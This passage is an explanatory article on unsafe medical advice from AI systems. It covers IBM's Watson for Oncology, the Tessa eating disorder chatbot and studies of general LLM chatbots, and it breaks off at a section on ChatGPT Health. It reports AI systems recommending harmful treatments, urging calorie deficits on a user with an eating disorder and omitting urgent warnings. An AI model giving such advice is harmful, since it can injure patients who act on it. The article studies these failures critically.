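# Unsafe medical advice from AI systems: Watson for Oncology, Tessa and health chatbots

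## Watson for Oncology, 2012 to 2022: cancer advice learned from invented patients

Medical advice from an artificial intelligence (AI) system is unsafe if following it could injure someone, even if no one follows it.

The systems that give such advice differ in how they produce it and who reads it. Clinical decision support software advises a clinician, who makes the decision. IBM's Watson for Oncology was one example. Cancer specialists taught it which treatments to prefer for which patients, and hospital doctors received its output. A rule-based chatbot answers messages from the public with replies selected from text that people wrote in advance. Tessa, an eating disorder chatbot that went offline in 2023, began as one. A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and composes new replies word by word. General chatbots such as ChatGPT run on LLMs, and anyone can ask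 them about a symptom. Wu, Aseem and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making*, warn that LLMs work from statistical associations between words and can therefore produce plausible but false statements.

A doctor who receives a dangerous suggestion may recognise it before it reaches a patient, but a person alone at home with chest pain has nobody to check the advice.

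Advice can be unsafe because it recommends something harmful, such as a drug that worsens bleeding in a patient who is already bleeding. This is an error of commission. Advice can also be unsafe because it leaves out something the patient needs, such as an instruction to go to hospital tonight. This is an error of omission, and it is harder to spot because a reply can be dangerous even when every sentence in it is correct. The best-known example from Watson for Oncology is an error of commission.

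### How the system produced a recommendation

IBM built the original Watson to play the television quiz "Jeopardy!", which it won in 2011. According to *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021), IBM's executives then looked for a business to build on it and chose health care, starting with cancer. Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recalled that when he proposed something narrower, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a particular drug, he was told he didn't understand.

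In 2012 IBM and Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center, a leading cancer hospital in New York, agreed that the hospital's doctors would train Watson. Much of what outsiders know about the product comes from two investigations by STAT, a medical news site. *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) gives the date of the agreement. The earlier investigation, from September 2017, is available from Scientific American as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

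A hospital that used the product first had to get the patient's details into it. At Jupiter Medical Center in Florida a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing them in, then clicked a button marked "Ask Watson". The software returned a list of treatments in three groups, which Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Using Artificial Intelligence (Watson for Oncology) for Treatment Recommendations Amongst Chinese Patients*, define as follows:

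- "Recommended" treatments had strong evidence behind them. The screen showed them in green.
- "For consideration", in orange, meant a potentially suitable alternative.
- "Not recommended", in red, meant that strong evidence counted against the treatment or that the patient had a contraindication, a condition that rules the treatment out.

Some cases fell outside what the software supported, and for those it returned nothing.

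People did this sorting. STAT's reporters sat in on a training session for bladder cancer with five IBM engineers and three oncologists. The doctors had to decide what Watson should advise for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The surgeon said that removing the bladder rarely cured such patients. Another option was more chemotherapy combined with radiation. "You don't know if something should be in green without evidence," said Marisa Kollmeier, the radiation oncologist. The group had to continue anyway. Watson's later advice followed the preferences of the hospital's doctors, and it was not trained to factor in whether earlier patients had lived or died.

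Watson's training determined its recommendations, and the software then searched the medical literature for articles to support them. This search made the product look more like a research engine than it was. Taewoo Kang, a breast cancer surgeon in South Korea, found that Watson recommended a taxane, a type of chemotherapy, for some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes. Kang normally used taxanes only after such spread, and the study Watson displayed in support concerned patients whose cancer had spread. The study did not explain why Watson had chosen the drug, because the choice was not based on it, and Kang had no other way to find out.

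Keeping the advice current took manual work too. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, pointed out that treatment guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed worldwide within a week, after one conference presentation. Watson's advice could not change until the trainers had added new literature and cases.

### IBM's internal slides

In July 2018 STAT reported on portions of two slide decks from IBM Watson Health. Andrew Norden, an oncologist and the division's deputy chief health officer, had presented them in June and July 2017, and they had circulated widely among its managers. The slides referred to "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" that customers and IBM's medical specialists had identified.

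Norden put much of the blame on Watson's training. Doctors and engineers had fed it synthetic cases, with patients invented by the hospital's doctors. For the eight cancers Norden listed, the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, and nobody had consulted a statistician about how many the system needed. One or two doctors supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer.

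A rough calculation shows how few 635 cases are for lung cancer. If patients differed only in the stage of the disease (four possibilities), the cell type (two), the mutation status of the tumour (three), general fitness (three) and the number of earlier treatments (three), there would be 216 kinds of patient. The 635 cases would give about three examples of each, even without accounting for other illnesses.

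Norden also found that the hospital's recommendations departed from the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centres whose guidance oncologists consult widely, and that some rested on an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". Doctors in China later made a similar complaint in a study of 1,977 breast cancer patients, which Wu and colleagues list. The doctors attributed 33% of their disagreements with Watson to advice that did not fit the network's guidelines.

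Norden's example of dangerous advice concerned a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended combination chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug that slows tumours by blocking the growth of new blood vessels. Bevacizumab's label carries a boxed warning that it can cause "severe or fatal hemorrhage", and doctors should not give it to a patient who is bleeding seriously, so recommending it was a clear error of commission.

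Memorial Sloan Kettering told STAT that it believed the case was part of IBM's system testing and that the recommendation did not concern a real patient. STAT found no mention of an injured patient in the documents, but this is weak evidence that no one was harmed, because IBM had run no clinical trial that would have counted injuries. The hospital's explanation is plausible, and testing is meant to find such errors, but IBM was already selling the product when Norden showed the slide. The reporting also does not show how common such advice was, because the phrase "multiple examples" comes without the total number of recommendations checked, and STAT described only this one in detail.

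IBM publicly described the training very differently. A product page dated February 2017 said that Watson for Oncology compared patient data with "thousands of historical cases". In about May 2018, ten months after the second presentation, John Kelly, the IBM senior vice president responsible for Watson, said that it "has ingested all of the Memorial Sloan data, historic patients and results". The medical director of thoracic oncology at Jupiter, a customer, told patients that they were getting a worldwide consultation. In 2021, *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li) still described the recommendations as drawing on thousands of Memorial Sloan Kettering's clinical cases.

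The hospital said that the developers had started with historical cases in 2014, but that IBM then judged synthetic cases, designed to represent groups of the hospital's real patients, to be better suited. Old records reflect old standards of care, which change fast in oncology. Synthetic cases can also include several treatment options, while a record shows only the treatment the patient received.

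The point about records is fair, and some outside experts accepted that hypothetical patients might train such a system well, provided somebody showed that they were representative of real ones. Jonathan Chen of Stanford University asked for that validation. Without it, two weaknesses remain. An invented patient has no outcome, so nobody can discover a bad recommendation by checking what happened to the patient. And a doctor trying to write a representative case will tend to leave out combinations of conditions that make standard treatment dangerous, such as lung cancer with heavy bleeding.

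IBM told STAT that it had issued 11 software releases in the previous year, which added national guidelines for several cancers, and that 230 hospitals used the product. The hospital said that Watson "provides safe treatment options" and that the treating physician had to make the decision. In the slides, Norden had proposed that IBM either add cases until a statistician judged the number sufficient, or build the recommendations on standard guidelines and mark the hospital's own preferences separately. STAT could not establish whether IBM did either.

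### Why agreement with doctors does not measure safety

The published case for Watson rested mainly on concordance, the share of cases in which its recommendation matched the treatment chosen by a team of doctors. The figure depends heavily on what counts as a match. Zhou and colleagues pooled seven studies that reported all the categories, with 1,738 cases between them:

| Where Watson placed the treatment that the doctors chose | Cases | Share |
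|---|---|---|
| Recommended | 959 | 55.2% |
| For consideration | 503 | 28.9% |
| Not recommended | 166 | 9.6% |
| Not available in Watson | 110 | 6.3% |

If only a "recommended" treatment counts as a match, Watson agreed with the doctors in 959 of 1,738 cases, or 55%. If "for consideration" counts too, agreement in the same cases rises to 1,462, or 84%. Zhou and colleagues used the looser rule for their headline figure of 81.5%, which comes from a slightly larger set of cases, and described Watson and the doctors as highly concordant.

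Neither percentage measures safety. In the 503 cases in the second row, the doctors chose a treatment that Watson had ranked as an alternative. Its green options were other treatments, and the tally doesn't show whether those would have harmed the patient. Even in the top row, Watson could have recommended a dangerous treatment alongside the one the doctors chose, because it could list several for one patient. In the 166 "not recommended" cases, the count doesn't show whether the doctors had picked a treatment they should have avoided or Watson had rejected a sound one.

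Many disagreements between Watson and doctors had nothing to do with safety. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, compared Watson with the cancer team at a Korean hospital for 65 patients with advanced gastric cancer. Watson and the team agreed in 41.5% of cases under the strict rule and 87.7% under the loose one. Of the 38 disagreements under the strict rule, 19 arose because the Korean doctors used S-1, a chemotherapy drug common in Korea but not in the United States, alone after surgery. Three more arose because patients wanted to join a clinical trial, and another three because patients refused a drug that their insurance did not cover.

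Zhou and colleagues retell the case of a real patient, from a study by Liu and colleagues, who had stage III lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended standard chemotherapy with radiation, which could have let the tuberculosis spread and kill the patient quickly. The doctors caught the problem and treated the tuberculosis first. A concordance table would count this disagreement the same as one over a drug the patient could not afford, so a system that matched the doctors in 99 cases out of 100 and recommended a lethal treatment in the other would score 99%.

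Agreement between Watson and doctors also varied widely from place to place. Across 26 studies, Wu and colleagues give a range from 23.2%, among 95 breast cancer patients in South Korea, to 95.8%, among 24 ovarian cancer patients in China, although their table also includes a figure of 11.9% for 42 gastric cancer patients. Some of this variation reflects insurance rules and drug approvals. In one South Korean study, agreement on metastatic colorectal cancer fell from 64.2% to 20.3% after the national insurer began to pay for biologic drugs, because doctors adopted the new drugs while Watson kept recommending older chemotherapy. A low score of this kind matters for patients, since anyone treated on the old advice might have missed a better drug, but finding that out requires looking at the individual cases.

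The best available evidence on outcomes favours Watson, but it is weak. In a Chinese study of 235 gastric cancer patients, those whose treatment agreed with Watson's advice survived for 30.0 months on average, against 16.4 months for the others. Two colorectal cancer studies also found better outcomes when treatment agreed with the advice. But none of the studies randomly assigned patients to treatments. In one of the colorectal studies, patients with advanced disease were less likely to receive treatment that agreed with Watson's advice and also died sooner, so the severity of the cancer could explain some or all of the difference.

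In one of the internal presentations, Norden described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". He also warned that, with the product already on sale around the world, a rigorous study "could be embarrassing at best". When he spoke to STAT's reporters, he dismissed the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling the product, asking whether anyone had ever run a randomised trial of parachutes.

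At one Danish hospital, doctors agreed with Watson in about 33% of cases and decided against buying it. At UB Songdo Hospital in Mongolia, which employed no cancer specialists, doctors followed its suggestions nearly 100% of the time. Nan Chen, whose company was the hospital's majority owner, thought Watson was most useful in this situation, because generalists with little cancer training would otherwise have treated these patients alone. That may well be right, but this is also the setting where the hospital's assurance about the treating physician's judgement is hardest to rely on. Researchers have since directly tested whether a clinician's review catches errors at all.

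### When IBM withdrew the product

On 21 January 2022 IBM agreed to sell much of its health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners. The firm's announcement listed the main assets, including the MarketScan research databases, the Micromedex drug reference and medical imaging software, but did not list Watson for Oncology (Francisco Partners, 2022). Ridley (2022), in *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*, put the reported price at more than $1 billion and noted that the deal did not include the core Watson technology.

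IBM had shelved Watson for Oncology by July 2021, when Lohr reported the decision. Lohr mentioned it directly after the end of a sister product, Watson for Genomics, which IBM discontinued in late 2020. *Challenges and perspectives in use of artificial intelligence to support treatment recommendations* (Duwe, Mercier and colleagues, 2024) gives a later date, 7 January 2022, without citing a source. Both accounts could be right if IBM stopped developing and selling the product around the end of 2020 and ended service to its remaining hospitals a year later, but neither says so. Duwe and colleagues attribute the end to the software's trouble with reading medical records, its dependence on US guidelines and a single hospital, and its inability to justify its recommendations.

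## Tessa, 2019 to 2023: a scripted chatbot that began to write its own answers

The researchers who created Tessa had experts on eating disorders write its replies in advance, because no clinician checked each reply before it reached a user. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a clinical psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US nonprofit, gave the team funding in 2018. The chatbot ran on a platform from X2AI, a company later renamed Cass.

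### What the researchers built

The team started from Student Bodies, an online prevention programme based on cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to notice and change harmful patterns of thought. Participants did better when a human moderator encouraged them, but moderators cost too much for a programme meant to reach large numbers of people. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team turned the material into an introduction and eight text conversations on subjects such as the thin-body ideal, exercise and bingeing. Tessa sent a prompt, the user typed an answer, and the software moved to the next line of the script. An algorithm could sort the answer as positive, negative or unsure and pick a matching prewritten reply. Certain keywords triggered separate modules from X2AI's platform,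 including one for users in crisis.

The programme was for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder but did not have one. A questionnaire screened out those who seemed to be ill already, and the team gave them details of treatment providers and NEDA's telephone helpline.

Between September 2019 and May 2020, 2,409 people sent Tessa at least one message. Most had come through social media, and only 210 had completed the screening survey. Seven members of the team read the transcripts, which contained 52,129 comments from users, looking for replies that were wrong or harmful. They found that Tessa sometimes praised people for the wrong thing. When one exercise asked users to name things that made them feel good about themselves, a user wrote "I hate my appearance, my personality sucks" and then described having no friends or achievements. Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing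 your great qualities!"

The script was written as if every answer would be positive. The team added a reply for negative answers, which began "Sometimes it is difficult to remember the good qualities that you possess", and used the sorting algorithm to select it. They also replaced most of the all-purpose praise with neutral wording, but this did not always remove the danger. When Tessa asked for a small healthy eating goal, one user typed "Don't eat", and the reply told the user to "pat yourself on the back". In the revised version, Tessa thanked the user for thinking about the question but still ignored the user's plan not to eat, which is an error of omission.

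After many such repairs, the team read another 26,305 lines of comments and found only a few minor errors. But the reviewers had no scoring guide and read about 2,500 lines an hour, or one every second and a half, so they could easily have missed subtler problems. Some of their changes had also introduced new faults. Chan and colleagues therefore advised reviewing transcripts regularly, even after a chatbot was finished.

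### What the trial measured

In *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention*, Fitzsimmons-Craft, Chan and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder to use the chatbot or join a waiting list. They report most effects as d, the difference between the groups in standard deviations. A negative d means the chatbot group's symptoms fell further.

| Outcome | At 3 months | At 6 months |
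|---|---|---|
| Weight and shape concerns | d = -0.20 | d = -0.19 |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | d = -0.29 | No significant difference |
| Acceptance of the thin ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of staying free of a clinical disorder, relative to the waiting list | 2.37 times | 2.13 times |

A d of -0.20 is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 58% of the women who used Tessa improved more than the average woman on the waiting list, compared with 50% if Tessa had no effect. The last row matters more, since the programme was meant to prevent illness. If 80 in 100 women on the waiting list had stayed well (an illustrative figure), odds 2.13 times as high would mean about 90 in 100 stayed well with the chatbot. Because the comparison group was on a waiting list, it is hard to tell how much of the benefit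 came from Tessa's content and how much from getting any attention at all. These results are also averages across the group, so dangerous replies to a few women would barely have changed them.

### From the upgrade to the withdrawal

NEDA put Tessa on its website in February 2022 for visitors at risk of an eating disorder. Later that year, Cass added an AI component to its chatbots, including Tessa. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, confirmed this in The Wall Street Journal's *How a Chatbot Went Rogue* (2023). He described the change as a "systems upgrade" with an "enhanced question and answer feature". The feature used a generative model, so Tessa could give answers that nobody had written or checked.

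The first known complaint came in October 2022. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Monika Ostroff, who ran an eating disorders association in Massachusetts, sent NEDA screenshots in which Tessa advised eating "healthy" snacks such as fruit instead of an "unhealthy" bag of chips. Ostroff thought this encouraged people to divide food into good and bad. NEDA passed on the screenshots, and the text soon disappeared. Rauws says that NEDA reported another unsuitable answer early in 2023, this time from the generative feature, and that Cass dealt with it at once. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, said she did not know which incident he meant.

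Meanwhile NEDA was preparing to close its helpline, which nearly 70,000 people had used in the previous year. On 31 March 2023, four days after the helpline's staff gave notice that they had formed a union, managers told them their jobs would end. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot* quotes a recording in which the board's chair speaks of "a transition to Tessa", expected around 1 June. NEDA denied that the closure was related to the union. Many callers were now suicidal or in a medical emergency, which the volunteers had no training to handle, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days. Thompson later said that the closure and the chatbot were separate decisions and that NEDA had not meant to suggest that Tessa could replace human contact. But the researchers had sent women who were too ill for their programme to the helpline, and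 once it closed, some of those people would probably try the chatbot on the same website.

News of the closure broke on 24 May. Over the following holiday weekend, people exchanged 25,000 messages with Tessa, seven times the usual volume, and many of them were testing it. One was Sharon Maxwell, an eating disorder consultant who had been ill for years herself. Maxwell described her conversation on Instagram. According to Gizmodo's *Eating Disorder Helpline Takes Down Chatbot After Its Advice Goes Horribly Wrong*, a NEDA vice president called her description "a flat out lie", then apologised and deleted the comments after seeing screenshots. On 30 May, less than a day after receiving the screenshots, NEDA announced that it had taken Tessa down.

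### Advice that is safe for some people and dangerous for others

Maxwell began by asking how Tessa supported people with eating disorders. The reply included resources for "healthy eating habits", and she asked for more detail. According to Upworthy Science's *Can AI chatbots help with eating disorders?*, she then asked whether she could lose weight safely "without engaging my eating disorder". Tessa said she could. It recommended a deficit of 500 to 1,000 calories a day and said she would lose 1 to 2 pounds a week that way. Over 35 minutes, it also suggested counting calories, weighing herself daily and measuring her body fat with calipers.

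Much of this is common diet advice. In The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023), doctors said that losing 1 to 2 pounds a week is generally safe for people who need to lose weight for their health, but not appropriate for someone with a disorder such as anorexia. For such a person, a calorie target and a daily weigh-in can worsen the preoccupation that drives the illness. Maxwell said that similar advice, given to her as a child, had led to her own eating disorder. Tessa's answer was an error of commission for Maxwell, but a reviewer who saw only the answer could not have said whether it was safe.

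Rauws pointed out that Tessa had recommended consulting a healthcare provider. That advice is sensible for a healthy dieter, but it is little help to someone who already has the calorie target and feels compelled to meet it.

Maxwell mentioned her eating disorder, but many people will not, and some do not know they have one. *Safer for Whom?* (2026), a study of how AI assistants answer questions from an eating disorder community, points out that vulnerability often shows only in signs such as guilt after eating or fear of gaining weight. Alexis Conason, a psychologist who treats eating disorders, gave Tessa a similar sign by saying, as her patients often do, that she hated her body and wanted help. Tessa responded with advice on healthy and sustainable weight loss, according to WMAR's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'* (2023).

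Other chatbots have the same problem. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (2026), Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues worked with clinicians and found that certain wordings in a user's message made LLMs more likely to give unsafe replies. *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice* (Chatterjee and Rascoe, 2026) reports the same concern about the chatbots that people now consult about dieting.

### Who was responsible

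NEDA at first said that "bad actors" had tricked the chatbot, according to TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*. Many people were certainly probing it that weekend, but a patient might well ask the questions Maxwell did. Thompson also said that the arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming", and quoted Rauws as still trying to work out how "a closed system" had produced such content. About a week later, Rauws told reporters that Cass had added generative AI the year before.

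After that, Cass and NEDA disagreed mainly about whether Cass had permission to make the change. Rauws said that NEDA's contract covered it. Thompson said that NEDA "was never advised of these changes" and would not have approved them. Neither Michigan Public nor The Wall Street Journal quotes the contract, which might show what Cass was allowed to do, but not whether anyone at NEDA knew about the change. NEDA did not pay for the service, and Fitzsimmons-Craft was no longer involved in developing the chatbot. Days before Tessa was withdrawn, she was still telling reporters that it couldn't "go off the rails", which was true of the version she had built.

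The snack advice is harder to trace. Rauws said it came from Tessa's prewritten text and had nothing to do with generative AI. Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written it and it was not part of their original program. Both could be right if the text came from elsewhere on Cass's platform, which had supplied Tessa with ready-made modules from the start, but nobody has confirmed this. If Rauws is right, a person wrote the advice, so limiting Tessa to scripted answers would not have prevented it on its own.

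In *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, published that August, Sharp, Torous and West (2023) argue that Tessa's sorting algorithm meant it had never been truly rule-based. They cite the praise for the user who hated her appearance as evidence, but it does not support them, because that reply was a fixed line of script and the algorithm was part of the repair. They are more convincing when they argue that nobody can assume a trial's results will hold after the software changes. The 700 women in the trial had used a chatbot with prewritten replies. By May 2023 Tessa could compose its own, and some of its users had a history of the illness that the trial had screened out. Both changes are well established, and either was enough reason to test Tessa again.

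It is not known whether the advice injured anyone. Maxwell and Conason were testing the chatbot and did not follow its recommendations. Thompson said that Cass had found about 25 unhealthy messages among the weekend's 25,000, or 0.1%. But most messages in a chat do not ask for advice, so the share of questions about weight that received a harmful answer could have been much higher. The count also covers only one weekend, although the generative feature had been running since some time in 2022. Thompson added that 5,200 people had used Tessa before that weekend without complaining to NEDA, which is hard to reconcile with Ostroff's screenshots from October. Someone who took the diet tips as good advice would also have had no reason to complain.

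### Later eating disorder chatbots

NEDA said Tessa would return once it was confident the program would run on rules, as designed. By July 2026, no one was known to have offered it to the public again. Researchers have since tested a generative chatbot on adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) summarises the trial, in which users improved more than people on a waiting list. Chatbots built specifically for eating disorders have mostly remained scripted.

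One of them, ED ESSI, gives a single 30-minute session to people waiting for treatment. Former patients and health professionals helped design it and judged prewritten replies the safest choice. *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* (Sharp, Dwyer and colleagues, 2025) compared it in Australia with information sheets on the same topics, with 30 people in each group. On a scale from 0 to 6, the chatbot group's average symptom score fell from 4.0 to 3.5 after one month and 3.1 after three. The other group's fell from 4.0 to 3.9 and then 3.7. The groups are easier to compare at one month, when about half of each had started treatment. By three months, 28 of the chatbot users had started treatment, compared with 21 of the others, so treatment may explain part of the difference at that point.

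During the trial, ED ESSI's alert for medical or psychiatric danger went off once, by accident, and the researchers reported no adverse events. This is reassuring, but they had excluded people at high risk, and finding no harm among 30 users is statistically compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 10%.

JEM, which teaches the public about body image and eating disorders, has reached many more people. It handled about 8,200 sessions in its first six months in Australia and its first six in Canada. *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada* (Sharp, Marini and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 230 users, of whom 57% said they had come because they might have an eating disorder. Average satisfaction was between 76 and 79 out of 100. The respondents chose to take part, and the study had no comparison group and did not measure eating disorder symptoms.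 Users reported no harm, though the researchers acknowledge they did not assess every aspect of safety.

When JEM cannot match a message to a prewritten answer, it replies that it is "just a simple bot", points the user to its menu buttons and lists crisis services. Some users will find that frustrating, and the researchers are considering a version that can also generate replies within scripted limits.

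## General chatbots, 2023 to 2026: how often their health advice is unsafe

Tessa dealt with one group of illnesses, and its makers had tried to screen out the people it might hurt, whereas ChatGPT and its competitors answer anyone about any illness. Early confidence in these chatbots came largely from LLMs passing medical licensing exams, which led some press coverage to infer that they would make effective doctors. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, explain why exam results don't show this. An exam question has one right answer and gives the patient's history, pulse, blood pressure and examination findings. People ask chatbots questions like "How do you fix numbness?" A safe reply depends on facts the person hasn't mentioned, so the chatbot has to ask for them or guess.

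### The bromide poisoning

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the treating physicians, describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Within a day he was hallucinating and tried to escape, and the hospital held him on a psychiatric order. After reading that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him, he had decided to remove chloride from his diet. He consulted ChatGPT, then bought sodium bromide online and ate it instead of salt for three months. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, far above the normal maximum of 7.3. He recovered over three weeks in hospital.

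The physicians never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. He told them he had read in it that bromide can replace chloride, and they thought this probably referred to other purposes, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer also included bromide, with a note that context mattered but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know.

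The poisoning is therefore certain, while the evidence that ChatGPT contributed to it is plausible but indirect. If the man asked about chemistry, the reply may have been correct, and the error was that it didn't warn him not to eat bromide. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson, when asked about the case, pointed to the company's terms, which state that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

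A single case can't show how common such injuries are, and many may go unrecorded because, as Draelos and colleagues point out, hardly anyone will search a patient's chat history after a catastrophe. Researchers have mostly rated chatbots' answers instead of counting injuries.

### Two studies of answers alone

Draelos and colleagues collected 222 questions on general medicine, women's health and children's health, using the phrases that search engines suggest. In late 2024 they typed each question into the public websites of four chatbots. Fifteen physicians rated the 888 replies without knowing which chatbot had written them. They marked a reply unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it, and problematic if, for any reason including safety, it fell below the standard of a good written answer from a specialist.

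| Chatbot | Unsafe | Problematic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (a few replies from 3.0) | 13.1% | 43.2% |
| GPT-4o | 13.5% | 31.5% |

Gemini's unsafe rate is calculated from the study's test statistics, which are consistent with 17 unsafe replies out of 222. Claude's rate was significantly lower than Llama's and GPT-4o's, but the sample was too small to show whether Gemini's rate differed from any of the others.

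Some replies gave advice that was plainly wrong. Gemini told a mother with herpes that she could feed her baby milk expressed from the affected breast, which could pass on an infection that is often fatal in infants. GPT-4o suggested giving water to a constipated baby, which can kill infants under six months old. Other replies left out essential advice. Llama advised a parent to ask a child directly about suicidal thoughts but did not say to go to an emergency department if the answer was yes. The most common fault was failing to ask questions that a doctor would have asked first.

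Draelos and colleagues estimate that even a 5% rate would mean more than two million unsafe replies a month in the United States. This is too confident because they assume that people's real questions are as risky as the study's. The team deliberately chose requests for advice because those can do the most damage. As with Tessa's diet tips, many of the unsafe replies would also harm only some readers, such as people with kidney disease who followed advice to eat potassium-rich food. Only one physician rated each reply, and nobody rated doctors' answers for comparison.

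Nicholas Tiller and colleagues reported a much higher figure in BMJ Open (2026). In February 2025 they asked five chatbots 50 questions each, worded to push the models towards misinformation, according to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions "somewhat" or "highly" problematic*. Of the 250 answers, 30% were somewhat problematic and 19.6% highly problematic.

Tiller's team counted an answer as problematic if it could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment or to harm. This is broader than "unsafe", since it includes answers that would only waste someone's money. Some of the questions could hardly lead to injury, such as "Will women ever beat men in an elite marathon?" (Hedrih 2026, *AI chatbots fail medical misinformation test, returning inaccurate and fabricated advice*). Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, produced 40 of the 49 highly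 problematic answers (CIDRAP, *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*). The ChatGPT version tested was 3.5, from November 2022. The team acknowledged that their approach may have overstated how common bad answers are. Their result is better evidence that leading questions could draw poor information from older chatbots than it is evidence of what ordinary users would have received.

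### What people did with the advice

In 2026, Nature Medicine published *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a University of Oxford study by Bean, Payne and colleagues that tested people using chatbots. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Then 1,298 adults in the UK each took one or two scenarios, imagined being the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions they were considering. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used their normal methods at home, mostly internet search. Each group supplied 600 answers.

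The researchers also gave the complete scenarios straight to the models:

| Model | Right level of care, from the full scenario | Relevant condition named, from the full scenario | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.7% | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 48.8% | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 55.5% | 90.8% | 73.2% |

People using the same models did worse. In each of the three groups, at most 44.2% of answers gave the right level of care, which was not statistically different from the control group. At most 34.5% named a relevant condition, and the control group did clearly better, with 1.76 times the odds. If a third of the chatbot users' answers named one, the control group's rate would be about 47%.

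The most common mistake in all four groups was under-triage, which means rating a case as less urgent than it is. Rebecca Payne, the study's lead doctor, warned in the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous". The trial supports a weaker claim, because chatbot users chose the right level of care about as often as people who searched the internet, though neither group did well.

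On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only 69% of the time in conversation, because participants often left out important details. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 of the opening messages were incomplete. In seven of those conversations, the missing symptoms came up later. In a scenario about gallstones, one participant reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour but didn't mention their location or frequency, and the chatbot suggested indigestion.

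The rest of the drop, from 69% to about a third, happened after the chatbot had mentioned a correct condition. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants finally wrote down, 39% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

Small differences in wording also changed the advice. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* compares two participants whose scenario described bleeding around the brain. Both reported a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One also wrote that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. It told the other to rest in a dark room and consider painkillers. Sudden onset is a warning sign, so some difference was reasonable. But in the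 first conversation, GPT-4o had linked the stiff neck and sensitivity to light to meningitis.

The models' exam scores did not reveal these problems. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the participants using it were right less than 20% of the time. When LLMs played the patients instead, they chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, and their results only weakly predicted which scenarios real people would get wrong.

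OpenAI replied that it had phased out the tested model and that its newer ones were significantly better at health questions. A spokesperson said that current versions were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. The conversations date from August to October 2024, so OpenAI's point about the model's age is fair. More follow-up questions should bring out some of the symptoms that people forget to mention, but they would not necessarily help someone choose between three suggested conditions. Ethan Goh of Stanford University also cautioned that people may describe an invented illness differently from their own.

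### The ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool for health questions. Many people use such tools for triage. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' triage advice, cites a poll in which 41% of those who use AI for health information said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider.

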